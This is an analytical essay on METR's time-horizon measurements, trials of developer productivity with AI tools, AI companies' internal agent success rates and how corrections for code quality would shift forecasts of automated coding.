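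Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. Together, that is about 12 minutes on a 93-minute issue, not counting time spent prompting. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to the code they kept.

The 9% is about 8 minutes of a 93-minute issue, far less than the 40 minutes of repairs in the table. Some repair work probably counted as writing code in the recordings. But the difference also suggests that developers seldom handed over a whole issue and then repaired the result. They mostly worked alongside the tool, so the trial hardly tested the way of working that METR's repair estimates apply to.

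### Insiders' knowledge and strict standards

The one-hour horizon is based on newcomers' times, whereas the trial's developers knew their projects well. If newcomers needed 5 to 18 times as long, as on METR's own repositories, a one-hour horizon would equal only 3 to 12 minutes of a developer's time, and a two-hour task in the trial would be much longer than that. The trial offers some support for this explanation. AI slowed developers more on issues they knew well, and the developers reported that it didn't use their unwritten knowledge of the project.

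The 18-issue study is a reason to doubt that missing knowledge often stopped the agent from writing working code. If newcomers had needed that much longer, the agent should have passed the tests in only 7 to 18% of runs, but it passed in 38% (the 95% interval starts at 19%). METR chose issues with clear descriptions and good tests, though, so unwritten knowledge may matter more on other work. Unwritten knowledge also helps people who work without AI, because a developer who already knows which line to change can finish in less time than it takes to write a good prompt.

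High standards reduced the gain from AI in a similar way. The developers knew from long practice how to meet their projects' rules on tests, documentation and style, and the AI often didn't. Pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, and developers spent about as long addressing reviewers' comments. This suggests that they took extra time to correct the AI's faults and meet the standards before submitting.

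Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five: over-optimism, familiarity with the code, large and complex projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge. With only 16 developers, they couldn't measure how much each factor contributed. They found evidence against six others, including outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. Developers who had used the editor, Cursor, before were slowed about as much as the rest. Because several of the likely causes are specific to large projects that developers know well, the results are compatible with big gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

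### When is a 50% success rate worth delegating?

A developer who gives a task to an agent has to describe it and check the result whether or not the agent succeeds. Suppose that this takes time c, that the task takes time H by hand, and that the agent produces a usable result with probability m. If the developer redoes every failure, the expected time is

T = c + (1 − m) × H

Delegating a task saves time only if the time spent describing and checking it (c) is less than the success rate (m) times the time it would take to do by hand (H). At 50% success, describing and checking a one-hour task must therefore take less than half an hour.

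The trial's tasks were longer than that. With a one-hour horizon and b = 0.8, an agent would pass the tests on about 36% of two-hour tasks, so the developer could spend up to 43 minutes prompting and checking before the agent stopped saving time. If maintainers would merge only 39% of passing changes, as in METR's March 2026 study before adjustment, the chance of a mergeable result falls to 14% and the break-even point to 17 minutes. A careful developer could easily spend 17 minutes reading an unfamiliar solution to a two-hour problem.

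The formula underestimates the time saved when a failed attempt is still a useful start. But it shows that a low success rate wastes time mainly because the developer can't tell in advance which attempts have failed. It also shows why it is harder for AI to save time on short tasks, and METR asked the developers to split up anything longer than two hours. If describing a 20-hour job takes only slightly longer than describing a two-hour one, an agent that can do the longer job reliably saves a much larger share of the time.

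### The February 2026 update

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
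| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% is better evidence of improvement, because the two estimates are more than two standard errors apart if treated as independent. But the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

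METR (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

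Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly lower the measured savings. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save 22% of the time across all ten, but if the developer submits only the eight, the trial measures 5%.

Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to report the time spent on a single task.

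The true speedup is probably larger than the trial measured because some tasks and developers are missing from the data, but the trial alone can't show how much larger. A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, starts from an overall speedup of 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raises it to about 20%, but the author chose values for this adjustment to favour high speedups.

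Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. They said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (the range of medians across three questions) and that they worked three times as fast with it. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the first trial found a slowdown. The survey covered different people and different work than the trial did, so its respondents may have been right. But the trial's developers had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on tasks they had just finished, which is a good reason to discount such estimates.

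### Time saved according to transcripts

Records of actual work by people and agents avoid some of these problems. Amy Deng (2026) of METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Deng divided this estimate by the staff member's active time, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

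The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised their productivity. The model usually estimated longer times than the people themselves did for the same work, and the transcripts leave out everything the staff did without Claude Code. Some of the work also wasn't worth much. One staff member assessed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 would not have existed without AI.

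Uplift, the factor by which AI raises people's productivity, depends on which work you count. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes the coding four times as fast.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
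|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | The old eight-hour day now takes 5 hours | 1.6 |
| Value | Geometric mean of 4 times the coding and the same meetings | 2 |
| New tasks | The new eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours | 2.5 |

The geometric mean is one way to value the two kinds of work, but under fairly general assumptions the uplift in value lies between the other two measures of uplift. A transcript study of the coding alone would give a factor of four. Much of the gap between the trial results and the more dramatic reports could come from differences in what was measured.

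The trials may also miss gains from running several agents at once, because they randomized one issue at a time. The person with the highest ratio in Deng's data ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52.

### Comparing two models on one task

METR's newest design accommodates developers' reluctance to work without AI by letting everyone use it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June.

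People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Participants couldn't choose the task, so they couldn't leave out the work that AI helps with most.

The 1.8 figure compares two models and doesn't measure how much faster people work with either one than without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of work agents do best. On a task that depends more on taste or on knowledge of an old codebase, the difference between the models could be much smaller.

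### Why uplift and autonomous success can disagree

A time horizon measures how often an agent succeeds alone, while uplift measures how much more people get done with its help. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, two agents might work on tasks a person could do in an hour.

The first agent produces a mergeable result 60% of the time, but the developer needs 40 minutes to describe each task and check the work. With failures redone by hand, the average task takes 64 minutes, slightly longer than the 60 minutes it takes without AI. The second agent never produces a mergeable result, but prompting and checking take 15 minutes and repairs take 20, so the developer finishes in 35 minutes and works 1.7 times as fast as without AI.

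The 2025 slowdown and the one-hour horizon are therefore compatible. In November 2026, every model in Hong's test fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but METR reported large gains for people using Fable 5. Those results are compatible too, because an agent that falls short as a replacement for an employee can still save that employee hours.

Better agents should improve both measures, but not necessarily at the same rate. If an agent's success rate rises but developers check everything as carefully as before, checking soon takes up most of the remaining time. In the first example, raising the success rate from 60% to 100% would cut the average task only from 64 minutes to 40. Uplift would then grow mainly if developers checked faster, or if they used agents for longer tasks that need little more checking than short ones.

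## What success do AI companies record on their own research tasks?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. Benchmark results imply a horizon of about a work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, calculates that at 80% success, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI records.

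The gap is real, but an 80% horizon measures it poorly because small differences in what counts as success change the horizon greatly. At 50% success, the gap is closer to 17-fold, and stricter scoring could account for a good part of that.

### How OpenAI counts a success

In 2026, OpenAI published two reports on its agents' work, both titled *Research acceleration*. The September report, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, explained how the company measured success. The November report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gave newer figures and used an updated method, so some of the September details may no longer apply.

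The tasks are real requests that OpenAI's research staff made to coding agents. The staff include scientists and people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded at each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. These lengths are estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

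OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. If agents succeeded on 40 of 100 tasks, failed on 30 and left an unclear result on the other 30, the reported success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The outcome of a bug fix is also easier to establish than that of a research plan, so even these records of real work probably over-represent tasks with a checkable result.

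### Success by length and type of task

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table show the horizons these figures imply, calculated by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates in each column, with the geometric mean of each range as its task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
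|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI warns that success rates may have risen partly because staff changed what they give to agents, not only because models improved. This effect could be large because success rates differ widely between types of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code that runs finished models for users. If those rates stayed the same but monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of these two types of request, the combined success rate would rise from 36% to 57%.

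The 25% is surprising, because benchmarks suggest that agents are best at writing code. Code for serving models has to run very efficiently and fit into a large private codebase, which may explain some of the difficulty. Monitoring can take a person hours without being hard, because much of that time is spent waiting and rechecking. Human time is therefore a poor guide to how difficult these two kinds of work are for an agent.

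Counting only "unaided" successes is also a demanding standard. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks, including those where a human helped. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong, but others may only add a detail missing from the original request. Benchmark tasks come with full instructions, so agents don't need the second kind of help on them.

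In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition and still have a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks without direction.

Staff also value agents, even though the agents often need help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, staff still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

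### Google and Anthropic

Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which summarizes how the company built and tested the model. Google updated the card on October 13, 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Naam calculates from the card that Google's internal 80% horizon is about 9 minutes, close to the 12 minutes for OpenAI.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents are automating some components with people still involved.

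Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by human working time. Claude supplies some of the ratings.

The 26% is a share of all the work, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on work that staff chose to delegate. If staff delegate few tasks, an agent could succeed on 90% of them and still lead only a small share of the work.

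### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overestimate the length of research tasks an AI can complete. Naam blames this partly on the need for tasks that a program can score.

The benchmark horizons in this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. Naam derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, by estimating the METR horizon that would correspond to a given ECI score. The table shows how many times longer these estimates are than the companies' internal horizons, all at 80% success. AI 2027 is a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress.

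| Estimate | Compared with OpenAI's horizon | Compared with Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for matched models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI estimate for the frontier on September 1, 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row gives the internal horizons in minutes. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes implied by its two published success rates, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data looks reasonable.

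If the first row uses the same 12 and 9 minutes, the matched models have benchmark horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. The frontier estimate is four times longer, presumably because it describes a stronger model than the ones that produced the companies' results. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore the fairer test of whether benchmarks overstate what a model can do at work.

### Why 80% horizons exaggerate the difference

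Suppose a company would count only a share q of an agent's successful benchmark runs as successes. It might reject the rest because the quality is poor, a requirement is missing or a person had to step in. To reach 80% success at the company, the agent then has to pass the benchmark's tests at a rate of 0.8/q. If q is 0.8, that rate is 100%, and no task is short enough for the agent to reach it.

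The next table shows how many times shorter the horizon becomes for different values of q when b, the steepness of the success curve, is 0.8.

| Share of benchmark successes that count at work (q) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.85 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.81 | 1.8 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | no horizon |

A q of about 0.81 would produce all of Naam's 33-fold or 41-fold difference but would shorten the 50% horizon by less than half. A model that does nearly as well at work as on benchmarks could therefore show a 33-fold difference at 80% success.

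The internal horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as they take humans longer. If the same is true of companies' tasks, a 12-minute task is almost as hard for AI as a 30-minute one. Using 30 minutes as the internal horizon would reduce the ratio for OpenAI's matched models from 33 to 13.

Comparing 50% horizons avoids most of these problems. With b at 0.8, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 37 hours. OpenAI's published success rates imply a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, so the benchmark horizon is still about 17 times as long, a difference of about four doublings.

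The 80% figures matter to a company that wants agents to work unsupervised. If Naam's estimates are right, such a company can expect 80% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. But no human comparison shows how often OpenAI's own staff would succeed at the same tasks. Even the professionals METR hired failed about half of their attempts at its longer tasks.

### Objections to the comparison

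An addendum to Naam's essay addresses three objections: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the ECI seriously weakens the frontier estimate. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 150 hours, or nearly four work weeks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models have a horizon of about one work week on METR's updated suite. If that refers to the 50% horizon, the frontier estimate is about four times too high, and so are the ratios of 133 and 177. The objection weakens the ratio of 33 much less, because the 37-hour figure for OpenAI's matched models agrees well with METR's result.

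Even horizons that METR measures directly are uncertain. ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold error in human times, which would put the ratio for OpenAI anywhere from 14 to 76.

Anthropic could be ahead, but its published data don't show whether it is, because the share of work that Claude leads can't be converted into a time horizon. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's and calls on it to do so. Outside review hasn't resolved the question either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A lead for Anthropic also wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than on benchmarks.

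Some of a company's research tasks may be impossible, such as finding a bug that isn't there or making a method work that can't. METR specifies its tasks more carefully, so fewer of them should be impossible, although there are some that no person completed. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, the effect is the same as a q of 0.85, so the 80% horizon would be nearly six times shorter and the 50% horizon about 1.6 times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a lot at 80% success and are a good objection to the ratio of 33, but they explain little of the 17-fold gap at 50%.

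Differences in how METR and OpenAI estimate human time may matter more. METR's times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own repositories. OpenAI's reports don't use timed newcomers, and an estimate based on one of its own researchers would be much shorter. If the same range applied at OpenAI, its internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would correspond to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, and the upper end would close the gap.

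OpenAI's estimates could also be too long, as the language model's usually were in METR's transcript study. In that case, OpenAI's true internal horizon would be shorter than two hours and the gap would be wider.

Delegation can also bias the recorded success rate in either direction. Researchers have reason to keep work that they expect an agent to fail at, which raises the recorded rate above what agents would achieve on all the company's tasks. But people also delegate more ambitious work as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If requests also became harder within each range of length, success rates would understate how much the agents improved.

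### Is the gap widening?

Naam argues that the gap between real work and forecasts is growing every month, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Similarly, OpenAI's published success rates imply that the 80% horizon grew by only 30% from March to October, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown almost fourfold.

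But the implied 80% horizon is too imprecise to establish a trend, because it is far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks that determine the curve. If agents had succeeded on 33% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes.

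That 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the long-run trend of seven months. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months over this period, the gap between them and this horizon at 50% success widened about 1.5-fold.

OpenAI's success rates show no sign of a widening gap between benchmarks and real work. The odds of unaided success rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. On a benchmark with b at 0.8, seven months of METR's latest trend would also multiply the odds by about 2.9. The longer tasks gained at least as much as the shorter ones, whereas one would expect them to gain less if real work fell further behind as tasks got longer. The horizon grew more slowly only because the success curve became flatter. Better choices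 about what to delegate could have produced some of these gains, so the comparison doesn't rule out a widening gap, but the data are weak evidence for one.

### How much could come from scoring alone?

At 80% success, stricter scoring could explain the entire difference, since a q of 0.81 is enough. Stricter scoring could easily produce that q, because the adjusted merge rate in METR's March study was only 58%. A q of 0.58 would leave no 80% horizon, so either OpenAI's standard is more lenient than the maintainers' or its short tasks have fewer faults for a reviewer to find.

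METR's review data give a rough upper limit on the effect of test-only scoring at 50% success. They suggest that maintainer review shortens the time horizon by a factor of three to nine, or 1.6 to 3.2 doublings. The gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal results is about 4.1 doublings, so scoring could account for two-fifths to three-quarters of it. The difference between how long insiders and newcomers take could easily explain the remaining factor of two to six.

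Scoring could also contribute much less to the gap, because OpenAI's classifier may not apply a maintainer's standard. It may count a task as a success when the code runs and the researcher moves on, even if somebody has to tidy it up later. The complaints about slop suggest that this sometimes happens. In that case, most of the gap would have to come from the choice of tasks, the estimates of human time and the interventions that OpenAI counts against its agents.

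OpenAI could separate these causes by scoring a random sample of its internal tasks with both automated tests and blind review. The difference between the two pass rates would show the effect of the scoring method. Any remaining gap between the test pass rate and benchmark scores would come from the tasks and their estimated lengths.

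## How do automation forecasts use the horizon, and what would a correction change?

The best-known forecasts of automated coding extend METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace programmers. Dividing every horizon by seven would delay such a forecast by about ten months at METR's latest pace, unless the forecaster had already allowed for the gap between test and merge horizons when choosing the required length. If merge horizons also grew half as fast as test horizons, the delay would be more than two years. Forecasts from November 2026 depend much less on horizons, so the same correction would barely change them.

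### AI 2027: extending the trend

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the AI 2027 scenario's first major milestone, a superhuman coder, would arrive. A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include choosing what to research.

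The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. All lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours and a month is about 167.

| Assumption | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon on METR's suite | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| 80% interval for the requirement | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
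| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Median date for a superhuman coder | 2027 | 2027 |

With steady doublings, the horizon would reach 1.5 months at the end of 2028 and ten years in spring 2031. The medians are earlier because in many of the simulations growth accelerates, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 45 months, so the horizon passes ten years in spring 2028 and exceeds any finite length by the end of that year. The simulations also account for AI speeding up research, allow a few months to make the coder fast and cheap enough, and assume that companies' unreleased models are slightly ahead of released ones.

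Dividing the horizon by seven would delay the date it reaches ten years by about 13 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only two months if doublings accelerate. Uncertainty about the horizon required for automation matters more. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would reach the upper end of Lifland's interval more than five years after the lower end.

In May 2025, Lifland moved the median forecast from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest single change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the median by 13 months. A sevenfold discount would have moved it by about as much.

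### AI 2027: benchmarks and gaps

The second method uses METR's RE-Bench research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated AI scores on these problems and expected AIs to reach roughly the level of the best human in 2026. They then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to get from there to a superhuman coder. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates.

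| Remaining gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

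The forecasts use the horizon in the first row, and the third row is the main allowance for messiness. Jurkovic based the third-row estimate partly on METR's messiness results, which showed that on tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on the messier half was about seven months behind that on the tidier half. FutureSearch allowed more time, partly because agents on RE-Bench had checked their score about ten times as often as human experts did.

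No row covers whether a maintainer would accept code that passes its tests. If a sevenfold discount adds a 13-month delay, that would exceed the 11.5 months Lifland allowed for missing tests and unknown gaps combined. FutureSearch allowed 33 months for the same two rows, which would more than cover it.

Lifland gave this method more weight than the first because it models the gaps explicitly instead of including them in a longer required horizon. The updated median was March 2030. The authors later found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development and had moved the median by about nine months.

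### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new model in December 2025. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The model uses the horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithms) an Automated Coder needs, then simulates how fast companies will reach that level. Each forecaster chooses the horizon required for an Automated Coder, which has to include any allowance for messy work or poor code.

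AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports how Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, changed their estimates.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon (Kokotajlo) | 3 years | 1 year |
| Doubling time (Kokotajlo) | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Doubling time (Lifland) | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Median date (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
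| Median date (Lifland) | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo cut the required horizon by 1.6 doublings because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. That is more than half of what METR's sevenfold discount for maintainer review would add.

By August 2026, the forecasters were unhappy with the horizon as their only anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other anchors, company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight.

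The simple version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If current uplift were 1.5, the date would be five months later.

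Uplift in principle accounts for repairs, since code that takes hours to fix saves little time, but estimates of it rely on staff surveys and on how much code people merge. Kwa (2026) calculated that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, based on contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines for the same function, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in functionality. Forecasts that replace the horizon with uplift would therefore still need to account for code quality.

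### The November 2026 forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

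| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste (judgment about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

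The four trend methods have no required horizon. The forecast in the first row still uses the horizon as one of three anchors, but it keeps only runs that match the reported speedup, which limits how much the horizon can affect the date. Dividing METR's horizons by seven would therefore change these forecasts very little.

METR's twofold figure still depends on benchmarks, because it comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A constant discount would not change the measured pace. But if progress has sped up mainly on tasks that a program can check, as Epoch AI's comparison of four capability measures suggested, the index could overstate the acceleration for research as a whole. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, but says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

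### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a much later date, with a median of late 2032 for AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development. Thomas Kwa built the model in February 2026 by simplifying the AI Futures Model to eight parameters.

The forecast extends current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, and it defines its milestone by the share of the work that AI automates, not by a horizon length. A stricter scorer would therefore matter only if it changed the estimate of how much research AI automates now or how fast that share is growing. Although Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative, research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Kwa therefore expects extremely powerful AI even if coding never becomes fully automated.

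Kwa's model came out nine months before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, and it assumed that current rates would continue, so scoring explains little of the five-year difference between its forecast and the November ones.

### A worked forecast

As an illustration, suppose that automated coding requires a 50% horizon of one work-month (167 hours), that the best model's test horizon is 40 hours in December 2026, and that test horizons double every 3.6 months.

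Without a correction, the horizon has to grow 4.2-fold, which takes 2.1 doublings. A sevenfold discount lowers the starting point to a merge horizon of 5.7 hours, which has to grow 29-fold, or 4.9 doublings. The third case also starts at 5.7 hours, with the merge horizon doubling every 7.2 months. The last column repeats the calculation for a requirement of ten work-years.

| Correction | One work-month | Ten work-years |
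|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months (July 2027) | 32 months |
| Sevenfold constant discount | 18 months (mid-2028) | 42 months |
| Sevenfold discount, and merge horizon doubles half as fast | 35 months (November 2029) | 85 months |

The constant discount adds 10 months to a forecast, whatever time horizon the forecaster requires for automation. The slower doubling adds another 17 months if the required horizon is one month and another 42 if it is ten years, so it matters most to forecasters who require long horizons. METR's data are also compatible with a threefold or ninefold discount, which would add 6 or 11 months, respectively, instead of 10.

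The third case is probably close to a pessimistic limit. By the time the merge horizon reached one month, the test horizon would be 17 work-years. Developers would have strong reasons to train models for quality long before the gap grew that large.

If progress accelerates, the corrections delay forecasts by less. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the sevenfold discount adds about seven months instead of ten. Similarly, in Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, stricter 80% horizons, roughly ten times shorter, delayed the projected date of a one-month horizon by 20 months with steady doublings and by 11 with accelerating growth. METR staff replied that METR's own method is already closer to the stricter definition, so its published horizons may not need this correction. The comparison still shows how much a delay depends on the growth curve.

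### Counting the same gap twice

The second and third rows of the forecast are right only if the requirement is a month of work that a maintainer would accept, and often it isn't. Lifland started with a requirement of about six months on real work, timed against the best people, and raised it to ten years on an extrapolated version of METR's suite because the suite's tasks and human timings differ from real work.

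That conversion is a 20-fold discount, which already delays the forecast by 19 months if the doubling time is 4.5 months. A forecaster who divides today's test horizon by seven and still waits for a ten-year horizon is comparing values on different scales. If the 20-fold discount already covered maintainers' standards, the forecast date would be ten months too late with the inputs in the worked example.

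A forecast can consistently either compare the test horizon with the ten-year requirement or convert the test horizon into a horizon on real work and compare that with six months. With a 20-fold discount, a 40-hour test horizon becomes two hours on real work, and the horizon must grow 500-fold under either method.

The 20-fold allowance could still be too small. METR's March 2026 study suggests a discount of about sevenfold for maintainer review, and on METR's own repositories outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If both apply in full and are independent, the total discount is between 35-fold and 126-fold. This total should replace the 20, which adds 0.8 to 2.7 doublings. Multiplying 20 by seven instead would add 2.8 doublings and might count some of the gap twice.

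Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is harder to correct because it is a single judgment about the capability needed on METR's suite. If Kokotajlo was picturing an agent whose work sometimes passes the tests but is unusable, the requirement already accounts for that problem. A forecaster who wants to apply METR's review results to the requirement would first have to ask Kokotajlo what it accounts for.

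### Can the horizon bear this weight?

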